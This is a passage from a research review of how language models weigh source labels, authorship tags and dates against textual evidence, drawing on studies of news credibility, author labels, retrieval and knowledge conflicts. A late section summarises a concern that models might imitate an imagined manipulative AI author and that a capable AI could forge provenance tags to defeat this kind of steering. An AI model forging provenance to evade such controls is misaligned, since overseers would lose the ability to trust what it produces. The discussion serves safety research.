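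Instructions worked better when they gave the model another basis for choosing. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to choose Amazon sellers by price, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. When Song and colleagues told agents that the dispreferred shop was usually cheap, the agents chose the preferred shop's product less often, by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction counters one assumption about a source with another, so it is a poor remedy if the agent is meant to judge the product itself.

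### Why an older study found that relevance matters most

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They collected controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs arguing for each answer. They then showed models one paragraph from each side and defined a paragraph's win rate as how often the model's answer agreed with it.

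Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, which should be irrelevant. Adding "The following text is about the question:", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially, as did adding a sentence that made the paragraph's answer obvious. Edits that might impress a human reader, such as adding scientific references, technical language or a more objective tone, generally had no effect or made the paragraph less convincing.

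The main reason for the difference is that these models never saw a source label. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings. Their marks of credibility were all inside the body, where any writer can add them. The study therefore shows that models were unimpressed by the look of authority in a text, not that they ignored the name of an authority above it. The experiments differ in several other ways too:

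| Study | What the model chooses | How the texts differ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Yes or no | Opposite answers, with varying relevance and style | None |
| Schuster and colleagues | One disputed detail | One value in a table | Invented source |
| Khan and colleagues, news test | An article to publish | Real articles with different political leanings | Real outlet |
| Song and colleagues | Results to show a user | Real items that meet the same or nearly the same requirements | Web address |

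The task matters because relevance can determine which passage a model follows only if one passage is more relevant than the other. In Wan and colleagues' task, one paragraph might answer the question directly while the other discussed it in passing, so a model could do well by finding the clearer answer. Schuster and colleagues' two tables answer the question equally directly. Wan and colleagues also told models to use only the information in the text, which discourages them from using what they know about sources.

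The age of the models may also matter. Wan and colleagues tested systems from 2023, mainly Llama 2 and its relatives, along with GPT-4 and Claude Instant. The correlation between relevance and win rate held for every model except GPT-4, although the GPT-4 analysis used only 38 paragraphs. In the later studies, larger models generally had stronger source preferences than smaller ones, and newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones. But nobody has separated the effect of a model's age from the effects of the task and the label. Wan and colleagues' paragraphs came from pages with known addresses, so researchers could repeat the experiment on current models, placing the correct address, a swapped address or no address above each paragraph.

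## Does a trusted name rescue badly sourced writing?

A trusted name did rescue badly sourced writing in the most direct test so far, *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026). The study varied the quality of the text as well as its source, whereas Schuster and colleagues kept their tables equally plausible. Liao and Cao showed a model well-sourced and badly sourced news articles under the names of trusted and distrusted outlets, and asked whether the source was credible. On average, the model leaned toward "yes" for badly sourced articles under a trusted name and toward "no" for well-sourced articles under a distrusted one.

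Part of this result probably comes from asking about the source. An outlet's name makes much less difference in text-only experiments that ask about a fact instead.

### Articles as pictures

Liao and Cao tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They turned each article into a screenshot of a news page with the outlet's name in a masthead at the top. The masthead serves the same purpose as a header, but the model receives it as part of an image that also includes fonts and layout.

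The results may therefore not carry over exactly to a line of text above a document. Two other measurements suggest the difference is modest for newspaper pages. With a generic masthead, broadsheet and tabloid pages scored about the same as equivalent plain text in a text-only model, although a social media layout scored much lower. Scores also differed more between outlets when their names appeared in ordinary lettering than when their logos were shown, so the effect doesn't depend on recognizing a logo.

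The six articles covered uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir repair and the storage of vaccines. Each had two versions with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version attributed its claims to named people and public records, and hedged carefully. The red-flag version relied on phrases such as "sources say", mentioned no records and had a sensational tone. Each version appeared under all eight mastheads, which gave 96 pages. The trusted outlets were the New York Times, Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC, and the distrusted ones were the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror, The Sun and the National Enquirer.

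The question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Liao and Cao scored the answer by its log-odds:

score = log [p(Yes) / p(No)]

A score of zero means the model assigns equal probability to "Yes" and "No", and each extra point multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7.

### Two conflicts, both won by the name

These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model that Liao and Cao studied most closely, with the equivalent chance of "Yes":

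| | Well-sourced text | Red-flag text |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Distrusted outlet | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

The name and the text conflict in two cases. A trusted name over red-flag text gave +1.58, and a distrusted name over well-sourced text gave −1.00. In both cases, the name determined which answer was more likely.

Liao and Cao don't report how red-flag articles scored under a generic masthead, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. A neutral version of the articles scored +0.76 on a broadsheet page with a generic masthead. Under the names of real outlets, both trusted and distrusted, red-flag text scored about 3.5 points lower than neutral text. If the same gap holds under a generic masthead, a red-flag article would score about −2.8 there, or a 6% chance of "Yes", compared with 83% under a trusted name.

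The model gave lower scores to articles with red flags, but it didn't give higher scores to articles with named sources and public records. These well-sourced articles scored slightly lower than the neutral ones under both groups of outlets.

The −1.00 average for distrusted outlets is negative mainly because the National Enquirer scored so low. Liao and Cao describe the Enquirer as the exception that stayed below zero even with good sourcing, which implies that the other three tabloids did not. On neutral articles, the model gave the Daily Mail +1.48 and the Daily Mirror +1.06.

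### The source-override index

To compare the two effects, Liao and Cao fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β(name) · name + β(evidence) · evidence

Here "name" is +1 for a trusted outlet and −1 for a distrusted one, and "evidence" is +1 for well-sourced text and −1 for red-flag text. In the table, changing the name moved the score by an average of 5.83 points, and changing the sourcing moved it by 3.25. The fitted values are half of these differences, 2.92 for the name and 1.62 for the evidence. The source-override index is the name effect divided by the evidence effect, which was 1.79 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36). An index above 1 means the name affects the score more than the evidence does.

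The index depends on which outlets and faults the experimenter chooses. On neutral articles, the BBC and the Daily Mail were only 2.43 points apart, which is less than the effect of sourcing. A well-sourced article in the Daily Mail should therefore outscore a red-flag article from the BBC. The New York Times and the National Enquirer were almost 11 points apart, a gap that better sourcing could not have closed in this experiment.

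Layout also contributes a little. The trusted names always appeared on a broadsheet page and the distrusted ones on a tabloid page, and without a masthead the two layouts differed by about one point. Subtracting that difference from the name's effect leaves an index of about 1.5.

Red flags lowered the score by almost the same amount under trusted names (3.29 points) as under distrusted ones (3.21). The odds formula gives this result if the name and the text are independent pieces of evidence. A suspicious reader would lower the score more under a trusted name, because sensational writing is much more surprising in the New York Times than in the National Enquirer and so raises the chance that someone forged the masthead. The model showed almost no sign of doing this.

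### Seven models and five cues

CueTrust, the benchmark in the same paper, extends the test to seven models and to other cues. For the domain, the page shows an address bar with nytimes.com or infowars.com. For the author, it has the byline "By Bob Woodward" or "By a contributor". The layout is either a broadsheet page or a social media post, and the authority quoted in the text is either a named expert or an anonymous insider. In all four of these tests, the masthead is generic. The table gives the source-override index for each cue:

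| Model | Outlet name | Domain | Layout | Quoted authority | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
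| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The name outweighed the evidence in five models. In LLaVA-OV-7B the two were nearly equal, and in SmolVLM-2B the evidence mattered more than twice as much as the name. The byline never came close to outweighing the evidence, although one famous journalist is a weak basis for conclusions about authors in general.

Larger models tended to separate the outlets more widely, but their index wasn't consistently higher. It fell from 3.44 in the smaller Qwen model to 1.79 in the larger one, presumably because the larger model also responds more to evidence. Because the index is a ratio, a high value can mean either that a model relies heavily on names or that it barely responds to bad sourcing. All seven models are small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, so their trend is a poor guide to the largest current systems.

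### The model can see the bad sourcing

A model might fail this test because it can't tell good sourcing from bad. Liao and Cao checked for this by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B a different question about the same pages: "Does this article cite specific named sources, records, or figures?" Well-sourced articles scored +2.17 under trusted names and +2.40 under distrusted ones, while red-flag articles scored −7.27 and −6.99, so the answers depended almost entirely on the text.

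So the model had the information it needed. When it judged credibility, it gave that information less weight than the outlet's name.

They then looked inside the network with activation patching, which swaps activity between two runs of a model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, and each passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran one page, called the donor, and saved the numbers at the final token, where the answer forms. They then ran a second page and replaced its numbers at one layer with the donor's. If the answer stays the same, the difference between the pages hasn't yet reached that point. If it changes to the donor's answer, the swapped numbers carry the whole difference:

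transfer = (score after the swap − original score) / (donor's score − original score)

With the Daily Mail as the donor and the National Enquirer as the second page, transfer was 0.03 at layer 17, 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. The effect appeared at about the same relative depth in InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

Liao and Cao repeated the procedure with pages that differed only in their sourcing. Over layers 19 to 21, average transfer was 0.76 for the name and 0.75 for the sourcing, and the two stayed close at each layer. But in these pairs, changing the name moved the score by 10.4 points, while changing the sourcing moved it by only 3.6. They conclude that the name and the sourcing affect the answer through the same pathway, and that the name wins because its signal is larger.

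This is consistent with the two effects adding up in the scores. But patching at the final token shows when each signal arrives there, not how the network produced it, so two separate processes that finish at the same depth could look much the same.

### Steering and a one-sentence instruction

If the judgment depends on one signal, an experimenter should be able to weaken it. Liao and Cao used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into simpler components, to find a component that was active for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. They added this low-credibility component to the model's activity while the model read pages from trusted outlets.

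With red-flag text, the gap between trusted and distrusted names shrank by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44 points. The trusted name's score fell from +1.58 to −0.76, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The same component also lowered the scores of four trusted outlets that were not used to find it, though less strongly. In text-only models, *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) likewise used steering to reduce deference to expert endorsements.

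Steering confirms that the signal affects the judgment, but it is a crude remedy because it reduces the model's trust in good outlets without increasing the weight it gives to evidence. Even after steering, red-flag text under a trusted name scored −0.76, about the same as well-sourced text under a distrusted name (−1.00).

Liao and Cao had much more success when they told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet, which shrank the gap by 89%, to 0.65. The score for red-flag text under a trusted name dropped to −6.67, and the effect of sourcing under trusted names grew from 3.29 to 8.02 points. Instructions to ignore the source had failed with Khan and colleagues' news editors, perhaps because the evidence in those articles didn't differ as clearly.

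The instruction may also work by changing the question. "Is this a credible news source?" can be read as a question about the outlet's reputation, but telling the model to consider only the article makes it a question about the writing. If so, the model was answering the original question rather than neglecting the evidence.

### When is it reasonable to trust the name?

A reader has good reason to rely on an outlet's track record when it adds information that isn't on the page. Nobody can tell from a screenshot whether a named official exists or whether a public record supports the claim. A tabloid's citations are worth less if it invents them, and a careful newspaper may have checked its anonymous sources.

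Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, discuss a model by Bovens and Hartmann that makes the trade-off explicit. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable and h the probability that the claim is true before anyone reports it. After the source asserts the claim:

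p(claim is true) = h(1 + r) / [h(1 + r) + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

p(source is reliable) = 2hr / (2hr + 1 − r)

Suppose a source is 90% likely to be reliable. If it reports a claim that we considered 50% likely to be true, the claim becomes 95% likely and our trust in the source doesn't change. If we considered the claim 5% likely, the report raises it only to 50%, and the claim's implausibility lowers the probability that the source is reliable to 47%.

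People also weigh a claim and its source together. In Collins and colleagues' experiments, some participants read that a clinical nurse specialist had recommended Valium for a severe cough, while others read that a drug addict had. Participants found claims more convincing when they came from a reliable source, and trusted a source less when its claims were surprising.

By this standard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers aren't obviously wrong. One badly sourced article is a tiny sample of what the New York Times publishes, so it should only slightly change a reader's view of the newspaper. The red flags cut the model's odds of "Yes" by a factor of about 25, which is a severe penalty if the page is genuine. The answers would be harder to defend if the question were whether to believe this article.

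Liao and Cao tried four other wordings of the credibility question, and scores differed across outlets by only 3.3 to 4.6 points, compared with 10.9. They don't report the source-override index for those wordings. The evidence may have lost influence too, so it isn't clear whether the outlet's name would still have outweighed it.

Their results do support some trust in the names. The model's scores for the eight outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses how factual news outlets are. With so few outlets, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also made clear mistakes, such as ranking the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror when the site ranks them the other way round. A good reputation is also relevant only if the masthead is real, and anyone can paste a masthead onto a picture.

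The names had a similar effect in screenshots of seven real news sites. In a separate test with seven new outlets, the gap between trusted and distrusted names was larger, at 9.33 points. But neither test varied the quality of the sourcing, so the conflict between outlet names and evidence has been tested on only six articles and eight outlets.

### Text-only tests give the name less power

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. After each answer, they told the model that a news outlet had given a particular figure, and asked again. They used 132 real outlets and figures ranging from a third to three times the true value, and varied the outlet's reliability and the figure's accuracy independently.

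An outlet's reliability hardly mattered. When two outlets gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet only 51–52% of the time. Popularity had about twice as much influence, but its correlation with the size of the change was only 0.07.

This changed when the prompt made the model rate the outlet's reliability before answering again. The size of the change then correlated at 0.46 with the model's own rating. Those ratings agreed only moderately with professional ones, so the models still didn't follow the truly reliable outlets very closely. It seems a model can rate an outlet's reliability but barely use that rating until the prompt brings up the subject, as Liao and Cao's question did from the start.

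In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models three reports of a false claim about an invented person and asked whether the claim was true. Replacing invented outlets with Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC didn't make the models more likely to accept it. When the reports were worded differently from one another, three of the models already accepted almost every claim, so their acceptance rates could hardly rise. Llama 3.2's rate could have risen much further, but it stayed at 34%.

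When the three reports were identical, the famous names lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% in phi4 and from 76% to 50% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could be a response to a header conflict, since three news organizations are unlikely to write the same story word for word, but that explanation is uncertain because they often reprint agency copy.

Models can use a source's reliability well when the prompt makes it explicit. In one study in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read a log of river forecasts by two invented villagers, one right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10. On new forecasts, the models gave the better forecaster's predictions 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points more credence than the other's. For an ideal predictor that initially treated every level of accuracy as equally likely, the difference would be about 36 points.

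Another of Guan's studies has a two-by-two design like Liao and Cao's, but it varies how well the text fits the source instead of how good the text is. The models rated the credibility of meaningless statements attributed to a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Some statements used New Age language, and others had the same sentence structure but used physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence". Each model answered both as itself and in the role of survey participants, which gave 12 sets of results. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of the 12 when the statements used New Age language, and the physicist did when they used physics terms. People in an earlier study found the scientist more credible even on the New Age statements.

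The study used only two statements of each kind, all equally empty, so it can't show whether a trusted name rescues bad writing. It does show that the same label can help or hurt, depending on the text below it. Liao and Cao found no such dependence, perhaps because a sensational news story still looks like a news story, whoever publishes it.

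## Do author and date labels work like outlet names?

Whether a label names a human or an AI as the author changes models' judgments substantially, as outlet names do, but which university the author comes from makes very little difference. Publication dates seem to have a modest effect on how models rank passages, although the main study of them lacks an important control.

### Human and AI labels on the same writing

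Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how these labels affect literary judgments. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models compared the two versions and chose the one that better matched the intended style. They saw either no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version:

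| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the correct labels multiplied the models' odds of choosing GPT-4's version by 4.2, and people's by about 1.8. All 13 models were more biased than people were on average. The bias was similar when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". This matters because the first labels also named Queneau, who invented the exercises, which could be a fair reason to prefer his version.

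Without labels, the models had no overall preference, which left a lot of room for labels to affect their choices. In a larger study, 14 models compared Queneau's versions with versions written by each of the 14. Swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases.

One exercise had an objective standard because it used a lipogram, a text that must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". The English translation of Queneau's lipogram never breaks the rule, but GPT-4's version contains nine e's. Models chose the faulty version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, 18% compared with 39%, but with just over 30 people in each group, that drop could be chance.

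This doesn't show that the models noticed the fault and excused it. Language models are bad at tasks involving individual letters, and GPT-4o Mini even praised the faulty version for leaving out the "e".

The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In the Cockney exercise, models given correct labels praised the phonetic spelling in the human version. With the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same version "nearly incomprehensible". In the larger study, when a model argued about obeying the rules of a style under both labelings, it switched sides in 30% of cases. When it argued about clarity under both, it switched in only 9%. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reflect how the models chose.

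### False labels on machine-written passages

A false label can influence a model as much as a true one. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues asked three models to answer a question using ten search results, only one of which contained the answer, and to cite their sources. Each result carried the tag "[Human]" or "[LLM]" (for large language model).

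Some passages were original human text, and Llama 3 had rewritten others without changing their content. The passage with the answer always differed from the other nine in both its real author and its label. This table gives the percentage of citations that pointed to the right passage, by who wrote that passage and how the researchers labelled it:

| Model | Machine text, "LLM" | Machine text, "Human" | Human text, "LLM" | Human text, "Human" |
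|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 52.7 | 44.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4 | 57.2 | 44.8 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 60.3 | 66.1 |

Changing the labels moved these figures by 6 to 15 points, while changing who actually wrote the text moved them by less than 3. Machine text under a false "Human" label therefore did almost as well as human text under a true one. But Llama 3 had to preserve the content of each passage, so its versions may not have looked obviously machine-written. The experiment may therefore not show what happens when the text visibly contradicts its label.

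The content of the passages still mattered much more than the labels. Citing passages at random would be right about 10% of the time, and all three models did far better even when the right passage had the "LLM" label. The labels had little effect on the answers. In a version where humans had written all ten passages, moving the "Human" label from the other passages to the right one raised Llama 3's correct citations from 45.7% to 57.4%, but its correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.8%. GPT-4's correct citations rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, and its correct answers fell by one percentage point.

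### Nationality and university

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 subjects, such as pandemic lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. The same models had written the statements, so every human author in the labels was fictitious. Without labels, average agreement was above 90%.

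All four models agreed less with statements labelled as coming from "a person from China". Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6% over all subjects and 24% on international politics. On international politics, it fell by 14% in Grok 2 and by less than 5% in Mistral and o3-mini. But on one political subject, the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements that carried the Chinese label.

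In one of the researchers' examples, the header conflicts with the content. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was labeled "a person" and 0% when the label was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to oppose independence. An ideal predictor could infer from this mismatch that the label is false or that the author has unusual opinions, but neither is a reason to think the statement is wrong. DeepSeek detected the conflict but lowered its agreement with the statement instead of treating the label as unreliable. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

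Academic affiliation has a much smaller effect. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini assess ten papers from the journal PNAS under 40 invented names and four real universities. Compared with Harvard and Stanford, two little-known public universities lowered the papers' quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. Names that suggested a particular gender or race changed the average results by 0.3% or less.

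Having any named author had a larger effect on one result. As a reviewer, the model recommended rejecting papers with a named author 1.7 percentage points less often than anonymous ones, and the overall rejection rate was only 6.7%. A leading journal had already published the papers, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers.

A model can sometimes identify a paper's author without a label. While preparing the study, the researchers removed the names from the ten papers, but GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them because earlier versions or news coverage had been in its training data. The researchers then altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do this. These changes made the comparison between universities cleaner, but they also meant the study couldn't test a header conflict in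 which a paper the model recognises appears under someone else's name.

### Why bylines can still have no effect

These results fit the near-zero effect of bylines in Liao and Cao's news pages. Their bylines, "By Bob Woodward" and "By a contributor", both imply a human author. The names in Howell and colleagues' study also changed only which human had written the paper, and had almost no effect. The largest effects come from labels that change the kind of author. When Abolghasemi and colleagues replaced "[Human]" with real first and last names, the bias remained, presumably because a name is enough to mark an author as human when the alternative is "[LLM]".

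The effect of a label also depends on what the model is asked. Liao and Cao asked whether the page was a credible news source, and one reporter's name has little bearing on that. Haverals and Martin put labels on two texts of similar quality and made the models choose between them, so a slight preference could decide the result.

A low source-override index can also hide a small effect. If sourcing quality mattered as much in the byline test as in the outlet test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's index of 0.06 would mean that Woodward's name raised the odds of "Yes" by about 20%. That would turn a 50% chance into 55%, a bigger change than most that Howell and colleagues found.

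### False dates on search results

Some search systems use a language model to rank results by relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues tested whether dates affect this ranking. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then put a false publication date above every passage and had the models rank them again. The passage originally ranked first got the oldest date, January 1, 1926, and each passage below it got a date one year later, ending with January 1, 2025.

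After the second ranking, the top ten passages were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries. Ranking purely by date would have made them 90 years newer, so the text had more influence than the header. Individual passages moved as many as 95 places. In another test, the researchers gave a model's preferred passage a date of 1980 and an equally relevant passage a date of 2025. The models then reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average.

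Both tests probably overstate the preference for newer text. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would have made the top ten newer. In the paired test, every changed choice counted in favor of the newer passage. Fang and colleagues describe no control in which all passages had the same date, which would have measured how much the rankings change for other reasons. They note that the passages in places 11 to 20 also usually became newer, although they could have become older, which suggests some of the preference is real.

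Many of the dates were also implausible, since the passages came from web pages and about two thirds of them carried dates from before the web existed. An ideal predictor would mostly disregard a 1926 date on a web page, so the models might have responded more to believable dates, such as 2015 and 2025.

### Training with dates

Dates have more precise effects when a model has trained on them. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained Google's T5 model for *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). The model learned to fill in missing words in news sentences from 2010 to 2018, each preceded by a header such as "year: 2014". The header matters for sentences like "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", which should end with Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

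On a test of such facts, the model trained with dates scored 29.6 out of 100 for the years in its training data, compared with 28.1 for a model trained on the same text without dates. For the following two years, the model trained with dates scored 22.2 and the other scored 19.8. The test sentences didn't reveal the year, so they couldn't conflict with the header.

Ordinary models also use dates in a prompt to recall facts. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found some that respond to phrases such as "In 2004". Disabling these heads made the models worse at recalling facts tied to a particular year, but not other facts.

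Several later projects control dates through the training data instead of a header. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 separate models, each trained on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) also applies this kind of cutoff to finetuning. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained parts of a system on separate two-year periods and switched off every part too recent for the question, which cut errors from future knowledge by up to 15%.

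These projects exist because a date in a prompt can't remove what a model has learned about later years. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models to write as if they lived in the past didn't produce convincing period text. According to the paper, the only way to guarantee that no anachronisms appear is to train a model solely on text from the period.

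### Text that mentions events after its own date

Text can contradict a date header unusually clearly. An article written in 2015 can discuss earlier events, but it can't report the result of a 2022 election. If an article dated 2015 does report that result, the date is wrong, someone has edited the article, or it is fiction. One such sentence should be enough to override almost any date header.

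Anachronisms of style are weaker evidence. *Chronologic* (2026) compares an explanation of blood flow from an 1888 medical textbook, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular ...", with one from a modern language model, in which the heartbeat is the "primary driver". Those words all existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

Models can spot impossible dates when asked to. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged whether events were possible given when they could first have happened. Its accuracy was above 99% with six events at a time and 91–95% with ten. Models can also learn to date a text from its content. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a pretraining method that includes this task.

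However, no published experiment seems to have put an early date above text about later events and measured what a model writes next or how it answers questions. Dhingra and colleagues' model would suit such an experiment. A researcher could give it the header "year: 2012", add a sentence about an event in 2019, and see which club it names as Ronaldo's.

The closest evidence is an informal test by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, who asked the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, but it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed conflicts between date and text, accepting an article about snow in New York dated July and one about the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated in a year without midterms. Hubinger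 and colleagues give no error rates, and newer models may well do better.

### Why predict a human author?

Hubinger and colleagues are interested in these clues because of their plan to steer models with provenance tags. A model trained on web text learns to predict whatever text was collected, including text written by AI systems. If a prompt calls for better research than people usually produce, the model may infer that an AI wrote it and predict what that AI would write. They worry that this imagined author could be an AI that wants to manipulate its readers, in which case the output could be dangerous even if the model itself has no such aim.

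In one example, text-davinci-002 wrote a bland essay on the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." When the byline came before the essay instead, the model filled in "Sophia". It may have inferred from its own prose that the author was an AI. But bylines at the end of an article may be more common for AI authors, and finetuning may have made the model more likely to identify itself as an AI.

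Date and address tags could make a human author more likely, because a user could request text from a reliable site or from a time when AI systems wrote very little. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest tagging known AI text in the training data so that researchers can check whether a model is predicting text by an AI author.

Hubinger and colleagues see a limit to this approach, because a sufficiently capable AI could forge any evidence, including the tag. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI already exists and a 1 in 100,000 chance that people would produce the requested research. If the AI would certainly produce that research, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is the author, regardless of the tag. They therefore recommend against asking for work that people would be very unlikely to produce.

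In 2023, they listed several open questions about tags, including how training with tags changes a model's behavior, whether tags from reliable sources make models more accurate, and how finetuning changes the tags a model predicts. Gao and colleagues have since found that suitable web addresses make a header-trained model slightly more accurate. But the pretraining studies described earlier didn't use tags for human and AI authorship.

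### A "human author" label above machine-written text

Falsely labelling a machine-written text as human will probably influence a model that judges or cites it. The effect is less clear if the text has many obvious signs of machine writing, because neither Haverals and Martin nor Abolghasemi and colleagues measured how recognisable their machine-written texts were. An ideal predictor would be hard to fool with such a text. If 5% of the texts with a human label are really by machines, and a passage is 50 times as probable from a machine as from a person, the odds are 50 to 19 that a machine wrote it, despite the label.

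Hubinger and colleagues' plan depends on what the model writes next, which none of these authorship experiments measured. In the tests with ratings and web addresses, continuations mostly followed the prompt, so a label naming a human author above machine-like prose would probably produce more machine-like prose. This might happen even if the model correctly identified the author as human, since people can publish AI text under their own names or pick up its style.

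To test this, a researcher could put a human label, an AI label or no label above human and machine versions of the same text, then record which author the model names and how machine-like its continuation is. Ideally, the test would include a model trained with authorship tags, because these studies used author labels only as source labels in a prompt, and a trained tag could have a much stronger effect.

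## What if the text contradicts what the model already knows?

Recent models usually follow a single document that contradicts the answer they would give without it, and a trustworthy source label makes this more likely. They keep their original answer more often when the fact is well known, when they have already given that answer, or when the prompt includes an instruction to rely on what they learned in training.

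Some of the earlier experiments kept parametric memory out of the way, as when Schuster and colleagues invented facts that memory couldn't settle. When a model does remember an answer, there are three signals instead of two, and the header can side with either of the others. These are the combinations for a model that remembers octopuses having three hearts:

| | Text: "Octopuses have three hearts" | Text: "Octopuses have one heart" |
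|---|---|---|
| Header vouches for the text | All three agree | Header and text against memory |
| Header discredits the text | Text and memory against header | Header and memory against text |

The right-hand column contains context-memory conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts the model's parametric memory. Most experiments study these conflicts, usually without a header.

An ideal predictor would take its starting odds from memory. Suppose those odds favor three hearts over one by 99 to 1, and the encyclopedia is right about such questions 90% of the time. If those are the only two possible answers, the encyclopedia's claim multiplies the odds of one heart by nine, which still leaves three hearts ahead at 11 to 1. If the starting odds were only 4 to 1, the same claim would put one heart ahead at 9 to 4. A header should therefore matter most when the model's memory of a fact is weak.

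### Swapped names and fluent passages

Two early studies seemed to disagree about which signal wins. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question in each passage with a different name. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent generated passages that supported a wrong answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports that Longpre's seven models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, while Xie's models adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time.

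The usual explanation is coherence. Suppose a passage says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, discovered polonium and won two Nobel Prizes. If an experimenter changes only the name, to Lise Meitner, the other details still describe Curie, which suggests that the name is wrong. A passage written from scratch about Meitner contains no such clues.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested part of this explanation on 31 open models. They compared a one-sentence falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same falsehood. The passage made every model give the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-Base-8B, from 39% to 97%.

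Length alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers put 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the larger Pythia models followed the falsehood more often, but many Qwen3 and Ministral models followed it less often, by up to 39 points. Repetition might explain some of the effect, if the fluent passages mention the false answer more than once. Stating the falsehood twice made the Pythia models choose it 85–97% of the time.

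The experiment also doesn't test the other half of the explanation, that leftover clues to the original answer, like Curie's polonium, make models keep that answer. A bare sentence contains no such clues, so the comparison shows only that models are more likely to accept a claim when the text elaborates on it.

### What the task asks for

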